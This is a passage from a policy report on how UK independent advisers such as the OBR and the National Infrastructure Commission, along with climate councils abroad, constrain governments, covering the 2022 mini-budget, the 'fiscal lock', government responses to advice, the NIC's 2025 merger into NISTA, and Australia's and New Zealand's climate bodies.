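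Kwarteng called the statement a Growth Plan, but it soon became known as the mini-budget. The law required two OBR forecasts in each financial year, and the Charter required one of them to accompany the Budget. Neither required a forecast for a large package that the chancellor did not call a Budget. The explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* later described this gap. The promise to explain any disagreement with the OBR had no effect either, because there was no published forecast to disagree with.

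Investors reacted at once. The pound fell from about $1.13 before the statement to a record low of about $1.03 on Monday 26 September. The yield on 30-year gilts (the annual return investors demand for lending to the government for 30 years) rose from under 4% to about 5% by 28 September. That day, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. It bought £19.3 billion in total.

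The government then reversed its policies in stages. On 3 October it dropped its plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. On 14 October Truss dismissed Kwarteng and reinstated the rise in corporation tax, and three days later the new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, scrapped almost all the remaining tax cuts. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. The OBR's forecast finally appeared on 17 November, alongside new tax rises and spending cuts.

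### How much of the damage came from bypassing the OBR?

The missing OBR forecast was only one of several things investors were reacting to after the mini-budget, so the episode is weaker evidence of the danger of ignoring the OBR than people often suggest.

The policies would have worried lenders even with a forecast. The government planned to borrow heavily while inflation was about 10% and interest rates were rising around the world. The Bank of England had also confirmed the day before the statement that it would start selling gilts. An OBR forecast would probably have shown debt rising and the government missing its fiscal rules. Gilt yields fell sharply when Hunt cancelled the tax cuts, a month before the OBR published anything. But Hunt had already promised a full forecast by then, so the fall can't be attributed to cancelling the tax cuts alone.

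Pension funds made the fall in gilt prices much worse. Many funds had used borrowing and derivatives to increase their exposure to long-dated gilts, and had pledged gilts as security. When prices fell, their lenders demanded more security. The funds sold gilts to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands for security. On the day the Bank intervened, the 30-year yield fell by about one percentage point, although the government had not yet changed any of its policies. Bank staff later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices during the episode.

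The Covid-19 pandemic is a rough test of what happens when only the forecast is missing. Ministers announced much of their emergency support in 2020 between OBR forecasts. Sunak (2020), in *OBR 2020 Fiscal Sustainability Report*, put the first phase of that support at £160 billion and said that UK borrowing costs were at historic lows. Investors accepted large, uncosted announcements because the emergency was obvious, other governments were doing the same and the Bank of England was buying huge quantities of gilts.

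The most likely explanation is that the missing forecast made lenders more suspicious of a package they would have disliked anyway. They could reasonably infer that a chancellor who refused a forecast expected bad news. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that institutions like the OBR help to reduce government borrowing costs, which supports the idea that lenders value the forecasts. But that evidence concerns the effect of having such an institution, so it cannot show how much a single missed forecast raises borrowing costs. If a government bypassed the OBR in a calmer market, when pension funds had borrowed less, its borrowing costs might rise much less.

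### The Budget Responsibility Act and its threshold

The Labour government elected in July 2024 closed the legal gap within weeks through an Act that ministers call the "fiscal lock". It requires the Treasury to request an OBR assessment before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the Commons. If the Treasury does not ask, and the OBR considers the measure significant, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce its own report as soon as reasonably practicable. The report must estimate the cost of each measure, but need not be a full forecast.

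The Charter defines a measure, or combination of measures, as significant if it costs or saves at least 1% of GDP (now about £30 billion) in any year of the forecast. The OBR adds up costs and savings separately, so a chancellor cannot stay below the threshold by offsetting £40 billion of tax cuts with £20 billion of spending cuts. The OBR also combines all measures announced since its last forecast, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a package into several announcements.

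Temporary measures in response to an emergency are exempt if the government intends them to end within two years. The Treasury must explain why it considers the situation an emergency, and the OBR can produce a report anyway if it reasonably disagrees. Kwarteng's £45 billion of permanent tax cuts would have far exceeded the threshold, while the energy support might have qualified for the exemption.

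The Act does not stop a chancellor from announcing a reckless policy, and the OBR's report may come out after markets have reacted. It also does not cover measures costing less than 1% of GDP, and the Treasury can propose a different threshold if it publishes a draft at least 28 days before laying the new Charter before Parliament. But the OBR no longer has to wait for an invitation to assess a policy. An adviser on extreme risks would need the same power, since a department that suspects its plans are poor has good reason not to ask for an assessment.

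The Charter also gives the OBR a role in emergencies. A chancellor who wants to suspend the fiscal rules because of a severe shock must ask the OBR how bad the shock is, and the OBR must send its answer to both the chancellor and the Treasury Committee. The chancellor then has to justify the suspension to Parliament.

### The fiscal risks reports

The OBR has also reported on rare disasters as threats to the public finances. The October 2015 Charter required it to publish a survey of fiscal risks at least every two years and the Treasury to respond formally within a year. The OBR's *Fiscal risks report* (2021) called this duty to respond unique. Other countries publish similar surveys, but finance ministries or cabinet offices usually write them, so the government is reviewing its own risks.

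| OBR report | Treatment of pandemics | Treasury's reply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | No detailed analysis | Long report with a register of 57 risks | A year and four days |
| July 2019 | No detailed analysis | Short written statement, mostly about Covid-19 | Just under a year |
| July 2021 | A full chapter on Covid-19 | Letter about debt, Covid-19 and climate change | Eight months |

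The OBR's first fiscal risks report covered risks ranging from recessions to the cost of cleaning up nuclear reactors. Its main message, according to the OBR's *Overview of the fiscal risks report*, was that governments should expect "nasty fiscal surprises from time to time" and plan for them. The report included a stress test that estimated how several simultaneous shocks would affect the public finances.

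The first reply was the most thorough. HM Treasury's *Managing fiscal risks* (2018) addressed all 57 risks that the OBR had raised for a response. It also named the ministry or agency responsible for each, which many of the replies to the CCC do not do. Ministers invited Parliament and the public to hold them to account for managing these risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Fiscal Risks and Managing Fiscal Sustainability Report* (2018). However, the Institute for Government (2018) found many firm but rhetorical commitments on spending and debt, and pointed out that ministers had just promised the NHS more money without fully explaining how they would pay for it.

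Together, the 2017 and 2019 reports identified more than 90 risks, but neither examined a global pandemic in any detail. The OBR later admitted that doing so would have been valuable, since a pandemic was at the top of the government's own 2015 National Risk Register. The stress test did roughly anticipate the rise in government debt, about 30% of GDP, but from a different combination of shocks. That was useful to Treasury officials deciding how much debt was safe, but not to health officials deciding how many masks to buy.

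The Treasury's deadline for answering the 2019 report fell in summer 2020, during the pandemic. Sunak's statement described the emergency support and briefly covered productivity, climate change, tax reliefs and lending outside the banking system. The OBR called the reply "understandably limited". A duty to respond within a year is least useful to an adviser just after a catastrophe, when officials are too busy to reply properly.

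### What the OBR learned from Covid-19

The 2021 report dropped the long survey and examined three potentially catastrophic risks: the pandemic, climate change and the cost of government debt. It found that Covid-19 had affected 38 of the 97 risks on the OBR's register, including around two-thirds of those to public spending, so risks that seem manageable individually can occur together.

The OBR drew ten lessons, several of which apply beyond the public finances. It argued that nobody can reliably predict when a catastrophe will happen, but that economists can estimate its effects in advance, as earlier epidemics and official modelling had shown. It also warned that governments tend to "fight the last war". After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks safer, while advanced economies cut spending on preventive health to reduce their deficits.

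The OBR also made a case for acting early when costs can escalate. In its main climate scenario, reaching net zero by 2050 would add 21% of GDP to government debt. Delaying decisive action until 2030 would add another 23%. If the world did little to limit warming, UK debt might reach 289% of GDP by the end of the century. The OBR stressed that nobody could put a precise figure on such extreme scenarios, but even a rough estimate lets the Treasury compare the cost of prevention with that of doing little.

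The OBR added cyberattacks to its register for the first time but had not yet estimated what one might cost, according to its *Box sets » Fiscal risks report*, and it listed major wars as another possible risk it had not quantified. A risk without an estimate is easier to leave out of a budget, so an adviser that mainly produces forecasts may give the least attention to the most unfamiliar dangers.

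Sunak replied to the 2021 report in March 2022. The pandemic section of HM Treasury's *Response to the 2021 Fiscal Risks Report* (2022) praised the furlough scheme, the vaccination programme and the speed of the recovery, but did not say how the government would prepare for the next pandemic. The OBR had estimated that the health service might need about £7 billion a year for continued testing, vaccination, treatment backlogs and spare capacity for future outbreaks. Sunak mentioned long-term funding for the backlogs but not for the spare capacity.

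The letter did take up the last of the OBR's ten lessons, that "fiscal space", the ability to borrow heavily in a crisis, may be the most valuable tool for managing risk. This is sound advice for a finance ministry facing unknown threats, but borrowing that can pay for furlough after a virus has spread cannot quickly supply trained staff or a working test. The OBR could not easily have made this argument, because it is not allowed to comment on the merits of government policies and has no expertise in running laboratories.

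### Does the duty to respond survive?

The Treasury must still respond to the OBR within a year. But in January 2022, a revised Charter merged the fiscal risks report and the long-term sustainability report into one annual report, and gave the OBR more freedom to choose its contents. That report must cover risks to the public finances, but the OBR no longer has to publish a full survey of them every two years. The latest edition, the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), is entirely about pressures over the next 50 years, such as an ageing population.

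The Treasury has continued to answer each report. It published its reply to the September 2024 edition on 11 June 2025, about three months before the deadline (HM Treasury, 2025). Some replies have included practical measures. In its *Government Response to the 2023 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report*, the Treasury offered up to £10 million for research on risks to the economy and the public finances.

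The November 2025 reply went a little further. It announced guidance on implicit liabilities, which are private losses that the government might feel compelled to cover in a crisis, such as the bank losses that led it to spend £137 billion of public money on bailouts after 2008. A £15 million fund would help departments find ways to reduce these costs. That sum, like the one announced earlier, is tiny beside the losses it is meant to limit, and the replies do not show that ministers would have refused the money without the OBR's reports.

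### A leak, a resignation and a new timetable

The OBR's reputation suffered in November 2025, when outsiders gained access to its Budget forecast before the official release. An investigation reported within days, but there was no time to examine earlier forecasts in depth, and the report recommended an urgent expert review. James Murray, the minister who answered MPs' questions, said the government would carry one out (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025). The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December.

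The two remaining members of the Budget Responsibility Committee ran the OBR for more than seven months. The Treasury did not start recruiting a new chair until 20 February 2026, a delay that an MP complained about at a Treasury Committee (2026) hearing in June. In July the Treasury Committee, which can veto appointments, approved the economist Jonathan Haskel. The OBR kept publishing throughout, and its authority survived better than it might have if the mistake had been in the forecast itself.

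In November 2025 ministers also announced a law under which the OBR would assess their compliance with the fiscal rules once a year, at the Budget, instead of with every forecast. The Treasury Committee's September 2026 report describes this as the current statutory duty. The OBR still publishes a second forecast in the spring, but the government does not normally expect to change tax or spending in response unless the economic outlook changes significantly.

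The International Monetary Fund had recommended assessing the government against its fiscal rules only once a year. This should discourage chancellors from rushing out small cuts every spring to restore their headroom. It also means that for several months the OBR can publish worse figures without formally declaring that ministers are about to break a rule, although economists could work that out from the forecast.

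In *Don't shoot the messenger*, published on 23 September 2026, the Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental reform and dismissed the charge that the OBR has too much power over the Treasury. Its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, said the forecasts matter so much because chancellors leave themselves "razor-thin margins". The committee recommended an additional ten-year forecast, which would not affect the fiscal rules but could show the longer-term benefits of investment. It also asked the government to find time for Parliament to debate the annual report on fiscal risks and sustainability. That request suggests that MPs give the OBR's work on long-term risks much less attention than its estimate of a chancellor's headroom.

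### What bond markets do not punish

Lenders care about the OBR's forecast because it helps them judge whether the government will repay them without high inflation. If a chancellor hides the figures, lenders can sell gilts within minutes, and the government then pays more to borrow. They have much less reason to sell when a department lets a stockpile of protective equipment expire, because the chance of a pandemic before any particular gilt matures may be small, and replacing the equipment costs very little compared with the national debt.

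Even after Covid-19 arrived, lenders did not obviously charge the UK government more for preparing poorly and planning for the wrong disease. The UK economy shrank by 10% in 2020, twice the average for advanced economies, and the OBR expected government borrowing to peak at 16.9% of GDP, the highest since 1944–45. Yet the government could still borrow at very low interest rates. The OBR attributed this to investors seeking safe assets, including UK gilts, in a shock that hit every country. Central banks were also holding interest rates down. Better pandemic plans might still have reduced the amount the government needed to borrow.

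The OBR noted that catastrophic risks are difficult or impossible to price or insure against, which is why governments end up as the insurer of last resort. Insurance prices therefore can't be relied on to penalise a government that neglects such a risk, although an insurer should charge an ordinary client more for neglecting a danger. If an adviser reported that the UK no longer had enough laboratories to test for a new virus, ministers could ignore the report without paying any more to borrow the next day.

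## What did the National Infrastructure Commission lack without a statute?

The NIC had only a charter that ministers had written themselves. It had no Act of Parliament behind it, as the CCC does, and it could not count on lenders to react if ministers bypassed it, as the OBR can when a chancellor does.

### The Act that ministers dropped

George Osborne set up the NIC in October 2015, with Lord Adonis, a former Labour transport secretary, as interim chair. Ministers argued in HM Treasury's consultation paper *National Infrastructure Commission* (January 2016) that large projects depended on a fragile political consensus, which led to stop-start investment. An outside body would assess the country's needs over the next 10 to 30 years in transport, energy, water, waste, flood defences and digital networks, but ministers would still decide what to build.

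The government proposed to create the National Infrastructure Commission (NIC) by Act of Parliament. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed, and many suggested the CCC and the OBR as models. In May the government confirmed the plan in HM Treasury's consultation response, also titled *National Infrastructure Commission* (2016). The NIC eventually worked under much weaker arrangements, which are set out in HM Treasury's *National Infrastructure Commission Framework Document* (2021).

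| | Planned in 2016 | What the NIC got |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Separate public body created by an Act | Executive agency of the Treasury |
| Staff | Its own employees | Civil servants |
| Deadline for replies | 12 months, set by law | A year, promised by ministers |
| Information | Power to obtain departments' data and analysis | Promise that departments would share it |
| Accepted recommendations | Government policy with a special legal status | Government policy |
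| Regulators | Duty to have regard to accepted recommendations and explain how | No such duty |
| Answerable for its advice to | Parliament | The Chancellor |

The Treasury would have kept a good deal of control even under the Act. The Chancellor would still have appointed the chair and commissioners and limited how much spending they could recommend.

The Queen's Speech of May 2016 promised a Neighbourhood Planning and Infrastructure Bill. By September it had become the Neighbourhood Planning Bill, without the clauses on the NIC, as The Construction Index's *Where now for the National Infrastructure Commission?* (2016) reported. On 12 October ministers told Parliament that the NIC "can achieve the same objectives without legislation" (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2016), but did not explain how. Philip Hammond had replaced Osborne as chancellor in July and may have cared less about his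 predecessor's project, but that is a guess.

The climate think tank E3G warned in *NIC stripped of its independence and “set up to fail”* that an executive agency would have fewer powers and would not answer to Parliament.

The NIC was nevertheless fairly outspoken for a part of the Treasury, largely because of the people who ran it. Adonis resigned at the end of 2017 in a dispute over Brexit. According to Davies's *It's time to put the National Infrastructure Commission on a statutory footing*, Adonis's resignation letter said he had been told not to raise concerns publicly about the East Coast rail franchise. Davies, then at the Institute for Government, thought a statute would have protected the NIC from such interference. It would probably have helped, since the chair could have pointed to a legal duty to Parliament, but no Act prevents a chancellor who appoints the chair from applying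 pressure in private.

### Advice within a spending limit

The NIC's main task was to produce a National Infrastructure Assessment once in every Parliament. It completed two, in July 2018 and October 2023. In between, it studied narrower questions set by ministers and published an annual report on the government's progress. The report covered only the recommendations that ministers had agreed to carry out, whereas the CCC can keep returning to advice that ministers have rejected.

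The NIC also had to work within a limit that neither the CCC nor the OBR faces. In HM Treasury's *Remit letter for National Infrastructure Commission (NIC)* (2016), Hammond required its recommendations to fit within public investment of 1.0% to 1.2% of GDP in every year from 2020 to 2050. At the current size of the economy, that is roughly £30 billion to £36 billion a year. The NIC had to cost each proposal, allow for overruns and explain which proposals mattered most. It also had to publish the likely effect on household and business bills, because consumers pay for much of Britain's infrastructure through them. Ministers had considered limiting those costs too, but concluded that this would be virtually unworkable.

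The spending limit made the NIC's advice harder to dismiss because the NIC had to make some of the choices between projects itself. Without a limit, it could have recommended every useful flood barrier and railway and left the Treasury to choose. In the National Infrastructure Commission's *Armitt challenges government to commit to building a future infrastructure*, Sir John Armitt, who succeeded Adonis as chair, reminded ministers that they had received "a costed plan" within a figure they had set.

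But the limit bound only the NIC. Hammond's letter described it as "a planning guideline, and not a commitment by government". When the NIC asked ministers to adopt the same spending profile in their own budgets, ministers only partially endorsed the idea and said the pandemic had made GDP too volatile to update the figure. The NIC could not recommend going above the limit, however strong its evidence. In HM Treasury's *Remit letter to the National Infrastructure Commission* (2021), the Chancellor raised the range to 1.1% to 1.3% of GDP for 2025 to 2055. The NIC planned its second assessment around the top of that range, according to its *Data annex*.

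A similar limit could be useful for an adviser on pandemics, which would then have to say whether laboratories or stockpiles should come first. But the Treasury would set the limit before receiving the advice. If the main problem is that ministers spend too little on prevention, the limit could stop the adviser from saying so.

### Twenty-eight months for an answer

In the NIC's charter, as revised in 2021, the UK government promised to reply within six months in the vast majority of cases and "never longer than a year", the same limits ministers had chosen in their plans of May 2016. They answered the first assessment, published in July 2018, on 25 November 2020, 28 months later. The foreword to HM Treasury's *Response to the National Infrastructure Assessment* (2020) misdates the assessment to October 2018, but even counted from then, the reply took more than two years.

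Some delay was understandable, because a change of prime minister, a general election and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic all fell within that period, but it still did damage. At least a dozen recommendations had deadlines in 2018 or 2019 that passed before ministers replied. For example, the NIC had wanted the government to set out by the end of 2018 how it would tighten energy rules for rented homes. Ministers fully endorsed this in November 2020, when their consultation on the new rules was still open.

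In the meantime, the government had published a plan for full-fibre broadband, consulted on infrastructure finance and changed the rules on developers' contributions to local infrastructure. Armitt acknowledged early progress on water leaks and waste but called these "the easy wins".

The assessment contained 64 numbered recommendations. Two of them had separate parts, which makes 66 verdicts.

| Government's verdict | Number | Share |
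|---|---|---|
| Fully endorsed | 25 | 38% |
| Mostly endorsed | 21 | 32% |
| Partially endorsed | 12 | 18% |
| Not endorsed | 8 | 12% |
| Total | 66 | 100% |

Ministers therefore endorsed 88% at least in part, which is consistent with their claim of "over 80%". The 88% is not comparable with the CCC's acceptance rate of 23%, because it relies on the government's assessment of its own responses.

Some of the grades are generous. The NIC recommended spending £3.8 billion by 2030 to make social housing more energy efficient. Ministers "fully" endorsed this but named only two sums totalling £110 million, about 3% of that, with more to follow at a later spending review. They "mostly" endorsed restrictions on PVC and polystyrene packaging by 2025, but said it was premature to commit to further restrictions. The grade for flood defences, by contrast, is too low. Ministers only "mostly" endorsed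 a six-year funding programme because they did not want it to roll forward each year, yet they committed £5.2 billion, more than the NIC had asked for.

Despite the charter's promise of a clear yes or no, exactly half of the verdicts are "mostly" or "partially". In the eight cases where ministers did not endorse the advice, they gave no verdict, so readers have to infer the refusal from the paragraphs that follow.

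Ministers gave proper reasons for most of the eight refusals. The NIC wanted a target of 21,000 home energy improvements a week, and ministers objected that builders might put the number of improvements ahead of the energy saved. They rejected a limit on new nuclear power stations because the net zero target, which Parliament had adopted since the assessment, would increase demand for electricity.

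Ministers gave their weakest justification for rejecting the proposal closest to extreme risk. The NIC wanted a national standard of flood resilience by 2050. Where feasible, places should withstand any flood with at least a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year, and densely populated areas should withstand rarer ones. Ministers said they had chosen "an alternative approach" without such standards and promised new indicators to monitor trends. They did not say what was wrong with a standard, which would have made it easy to tell whether they had met it.

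The government's response to the second assessment is harder to judge. The one-year limit for replying expired in October 2024, three months after a change of government. On 19 June 2025 ministers laid before Parliament a ten-year infrastructure strategy that promised at least £725 billion, according to UK Parliament's *UK Infrastructure* (2025). It is unclear whether the strategy also served as the formal reply, or how much of the assessment the government accepted.

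Under the planned Act, a reply after 28 months would have broken the law unless ministers had the power to extend the deadline. They might well have given themselves that power, as they have for the CCC. But each extension would then have needed a formal decision, whereas the NIC's deadline could pass without one.

### The merger of 2025

The NIC closed on 1 April 2025, six months after the deadline for answering its second assessment. Ministers combined it with the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which oversaw the delivery of major projects, to form the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA). Labour had promised this change before the 2024 election. NISTA is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government's *Tracker* lists it as one of the cases where the government chose a unit inside departments over a separate public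 body.

The Chief Secretary to the Treasury and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster launched NISTA. They did not need a vote in Parliament to close the NIC because there was no Act to repeal. The NIC's charter had called it "a permanent body", but that description had no more legal force than the rest of the charter.

The government kept much of the NIC's expertise. The Chief Secretary appointed all ten commissioners to a new advisory council, with Armitt as chair, and Building's *Independent scrutiny of new infrastructure body will initially come from ex-NIC commissioners* reported the minister's assurance that NISTA would face independent scrutiny. NISTA still carries out studies and publishes a list of planned projects. But the functions set out in HM Treasury and Cabinet Office's *NISTA Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) do not include an independent national assessment. NISTA helps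 write the government's own ten-year strategy and then oversees it.

The council has much less freedom than the NIC had. The NIC chose its own methods and decided what to say in public. The council does not set NISTA's work programme, and its members must pass media enquiries to the Treasury and the chair. If the council disagrees with NISTA's chief executive, it can put its view to the Chief Secretary, and the chief executive must explain the disagreement. This is a small version of comply or explain, but it happens inside government, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the exchange.

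The commissioners' appointments to the council ran until the end of 2025 at the latest, according to HM Treasury's *New Council of Expert Advisors appointed in NISTA* (2025). A new chair, Julia Prescot, took over in February 2026, and five more members started on 1 July. The council may therefore have had few members for several months, unless ministers extended the old terms. Prescot and one of the five, Jim Hall, had been NIC commissioners. When NISTA announced the appointments in September 2026, it said the council does not sit within its "formal governance or assurance structures".

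### Would an Act have saved it?

There was a reasonable case for the merger. The NIC could recommend a railway but had no part in building it, and the officials who oversaw projects had little say in long-term strategy. In one of its last reports, the NIC named "a lack of clear strategic direction" as one of four root causes of high costs and delays, according to Pinsent Masons. NISTA can raise a stalled project with a Cabinet subcommittee and advise the Treasury while it is still deciding budgets. The Construction Index's *Government promises ‘new era’ for UK infrastructure delivery* (2025) described the NIC's recommendations as having been "so easily ignored". Other departments, at least, may find an adviser inside the Treasury harder to ignore.

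That argument supports putting strategy and delivery in one unit, but it does not explain why the public assessment had to end. Ministers could have merged the government's own planners with the project authority and left a small NIC outside to judge the results. The government was also partly responsible for the lack of strategic direction, because it took so long to answer the first assessment. Most plausibly, ministers had sound reasons to reorganise, and the lack of a statute let them drop the independent assessment without having to defend the decision.

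An Act would not have prevented the NIC's closure, because the government elected in 2024 had a large Commons majority and could have repealed it. Governments abroad have also tried to abolish statutory advisers. But repeal would have taken time and let MPs and peers propose amendments, perhaps to keep the national assessment or the duty to answer it. Ministers would have had to argue against those amendments in public before the NIC closed. Instead, they published the terms of the new arrangement nine days after it began.

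## What happened when other countries copied the climate committee?

More than 40 countries now have a climate advisory body, according to the Tyndall Centre. Several were founded by an Act, unlike the NIC, and later faced governments that wanted to weaken or abolish them. Their experience suggests that an Act protects an adviser's existence fairly well, but does much less to protect its budget or remit, or to ensure that governments listen to its advice.

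The UK model has spread less widely than the figure of 40 suggests. Almost every European country has a national advisory body on climate policy, but the European Environment Agency counts only ten with independent scientific councils that both monitor policy and advise on it. It adds that such councils have little impact without a clear role and proper resources.

More countries may set up climate councils. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in 2024, the committee that supervises compliance with the court's judgments invited the Swiss government to consider creating an independent body to monitor its climate policy. *National climate advisory bodies* (Averchenkova, 2026), a submission to that committee commissioned by Greenpeace International, compares nine existing councils.

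### How the councils differ

Averchenkova recommends protecting a council's independence by law rather than through informal arrangements, but a law does not guarantee a working council. Spain and Slovenia have both legislated for councils that the government would have to respond to, but neither was operating by August 2026.

Some councils consist only of experts, while others include groups affected by climate policy. Germany's council has five members. South Africa's has more than 35, including ministers, trade unions and civil society groups, according to the International Climate Councils Network's *How to Create a Climate Council*. A council like South Africa's may help unions and businesses accept a difficult policy, but the ministers on it cannot credibly judge their own actions independently.

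Staff numbers vary even more. Sweden's council has four full-time staff and eight members who all have other jobs, according to Climate Home News' *Around the world, climate change committees are steering government action*. A council of that size can comment on the government's analysis but would struggle to produce its own.

Most of the nine councils act as watchdogs, reviewing progress every year. Far fewer can count on a response to their advice, although the Global Challenges Foundation's *Climate Policy Councils Success Factors and Lessons Learned 2021* (2023) found that a legal duty to respond strongly influences whether advice has any effect.

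| Country | Members | Staff (approximate) | Recommends targets or carbon budgets? | Must the government answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About 8 experts | 65 | Yes | Yes, with reasons if it sets a different carbon budget |
| New Zealand | About 8 experts | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark | 8 experts | 28 | Yes | Yes, and it may also have to act |
| France | 13 experts | 15–20 | No | Yes |
| Ireland | 13, some from public bodies | 12 | Yes | Reasons on carbon budgets, otherwise indirectly |
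| Finland | About 15 academics | 5–7 | Advises on long-term strategy | No |
| Sweden | 8 experts | 4 | No | No |
| Germany | 5 experts | 3 | No | No general duty |

### What four European countries kept and left out

Ireland's Climate Change Advisory Council, which dates from 2015, is one of the closest copies of the CCC. It proposes carbon budgets, and a government that chooses a different level must state its reasons. The main difference from the UK design is that some members sit on the council because of another post they hold. One of them represents agriculture, and critics say this has made it harder for the council to recommend deeper emissions cuts where vested interests are strong. Yet Averchenkova credits the council with advancing the debate on farm emissions and influencing carbon tax reform.

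It is less clear what Irish ministers must do when the council reviews their progress each year. Averchenkova lists Ireland among the countries with a duty to respond, but elsewhere describes the duty as indirect, through the parliamentary committee to which the council reports. Both descriptions can be right if the duty to give reasons covers carbon budgets but not the annual review.

Denmark went further than the UK. Its Climate Act of 2020 requires its climate council, the Klimarådet, to assess whether the government's efforts will probably meet the national targets. The minister must then make a separate assessment and present new measures if the country will probably miss a target. Parliament examines both assessments and can demand further action. Averchenkova calls this a "duty to act" and considers it stronger than a duty to respond. It is stronger, but it depends on the minister's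 own assessment, so a minister who is more optimistic than the council can avoid it, at least until Parliament objects.

France's High Council on Climate was created by government decree in 2019 and written into law later that year. The government must respond to its recommendations, but the council only checks whether policies are consistent with the carbon budgets and does not propose the budgets. France therefore adopted something like the UK government's duty to respond to progress reports, but not its duty to explain why it has departed from a recommended budget.

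Of the countries that copied the committee, Germany left out the most features. Its Council of Experts on Climate Change verifies the assumptions behind government programmes, but it does not recommend targets, and no law requires the government to reply to its advice. Averchenkova argues that the council has less influence than its counterparts in Ireland and New Zealand because the government has no duty to reply. That may be right, but New Zealand's council also has more than 25 times as many staff, so the comparison does not isolate the duty's effect.

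Under a 2024 amendment to German law, the federal government must adopt further measures if the council finds two years in a row that projected emissions exceed the total allowed up to 2030. This trigger is harder for ministers to avoid than the Danish one because it depends on the council's finding rather than their own. But it covers only that calculation, so the government can still ignore the council's opinion of a particular transport or heating policy.

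### Australia tries to abolish its adviser

Australia was among the first countries to copy the CCC. In 2011 Julia Gillard's Labor government passed the Climate Change Authority Act alongside a law that put a price on carbon emissions. The Authority opened in July 2012 under Bernie Fraser, a former governor of Australia's central bank. Its job was to review the national emissions targets and, once the carbon price had become a trading scheme, to recommend caps on emissions.

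In September 2013 a conservative coalition led by Tony Abbott won an election after promising to repeal the carbon price. Within two weeks the new government closed the Climate Commission, a separate body that explained climate science to the public. Ministers could do this without a vote in parliament because no Act had created the Commission. Its members relaunched it as a charity funded by donations.

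Ministers wanted to close the Authority too, but that required a bill. The House of Representatives passed it in November 2013. The Senate, where Labor and the Greens together had a majority, voted it down in March 2014.

New senators took their seats that July, and the government now needed support from the Palmer United Party, founded by the mining businessman Clive Palmer. The party helped to repeal the carbon price but refused to back the government's plan to abolish the Authority. In October it agreed to support the government's replacement climate policy, and in return ministers kept the Authority and asked it to spend 18 months reviewing emissions trading.

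The same ministers wanted to close the Commission and the Authority at the same time, and only the Authority survived, which is good evidence that a statute matters. But the Act alone did not save the Authority. It required ministers to get the Senate's approval, and they happened to lack the votes.

### Eight years on the margins

The Authority survived, but the government greatly weakened it without needing to change its founding Act. Repealing the carbon price ended the scheme whose caps the Authority was supposed to recommend. Ministers still intended to close it, so they funded it for short periods, and its staff fell from more than thirty to about ten.

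Ministers also disregarded its most important advice. In February 2014 the Authority recommended cutting emissions to 15% below 2000 levels by 2020, and adding four percentage points that Australia had carried over from an earlier international commitment. The government kept its existing target of 5%. In 2015 the Authority proposed a cut of 40% to 60% below 2000 levels by 2030. The government chose 26% to 28% below 2005 levels, which was equivalent to only about 20% below 2000 levels because Australia's emissions were higher in 2005.

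Fraser resigned in September 2015, the month after ministers announced that target. The government then appointed a new chair and several new members. When the Authority published the main report of its emissions trading review in 2016, two members who had served since before those appointments, the climate scientist David Karoly and the public ethics professor Clive Hamilton, issued a dissenting report. They argued that their colleagues had fitted the advice to what seemed politically possible rather than to what the climate goals required. Hamilton resigned early in 2017. The economist John Quiggin followed in March, citing the government's refusal to accept the Authority's advice.

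As the dissenters warned, an adviser that ministers ignore for years may start to recommend only what it thinks they will accept, and a statute cannot remove that danger. Such caution is not always a mistake, because a modest proposal that becomes policy can cut more emissions than an ambitious one that ministers reject. But it leaves the public without an independent view of what the target should be.

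### The Authority's return

Labor returned to power in May 2022 and put targets for 2030 and 2050 into law through the Climate Change Act 2022. The minister must now make an annual statement to Parliament on climate policy and obtain the Authority's advice on the statement and on new national targets. A minister who does not accept the advice must publish written reasons. This duty is broader in one respect than the UK's, which covers only the level of carbon budgets.

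The first major test was the 2035 target. The Authority's advice to cut emissions by 62% to 70% from 2005 levels became public on 18 September 2025. The government adopted that range the same day, so it did not have to explain a departure from the advice. The Authority's chair, Matt Kean, had been a conservative treasurer of New South Wales, which made it harder to dismiss the recommendation as a Labor project.

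The Authority had suggested a higher range of 65% to 75% in a consultation paper the year before. It had sound reasons to reconsider, including what industry could realistically achieve. But because the final advice and the decision appeared together, outsiders could not easily tell whether the Authority had persuaded ministers or had settled on a range it expected them to accept. The UK's timetable is better in this respect because it left more than a year for public discussion of the CCC's figure for the Seventh Carbon Budget.

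### New Zealand narrows the remit

New Zealand created its Climate Change Commission in 2019. The Commission recommends emissions budgets, the country's equivalent of carbon budgets, and publishes an annual monitoring report. The law also required it to advise on the direction of policy before ministers wrote each five-year emissions reduction plan. The courts have confirmed that UK ministers have no comparable duty to consider the CCC's advice when they prepare their plans.

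In November 2025 the climate minister, Simon Watts, announced that the government would end that requirement. He called the system "unnecessarily complex and duplicative in parts" in the National Party's *Improving New Zealand's climate change act* (2025). The government introduced a bill on 15 July 2026, and the Ministry for the Environment's *About the amendment Bill* describes the proposed changes.

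| Part of the system | Existing law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's advice before an emissions reduction plan | Required | Only if the minister asks |
| Commission's public consultation on emissions budgets | Required | Optional |
| Government's reply to the annual monitoring report | Within three months | At any time in the same calendar year |
| Government's reply to the report at the end of an emissions budget | Within three months | Within six months |
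| Commission's next advice on the 2050 target | 2029 | 2031 |

The bill would also move the monitoring report from July to April, so ministers could wait about eight months to answer it. By then the Commission would be preparing its next report. Averchenkova says the reforms would delay the obligation to respond by two years, but in the ministry's timetable the two-year delay applies to the next review of the 2050 target.

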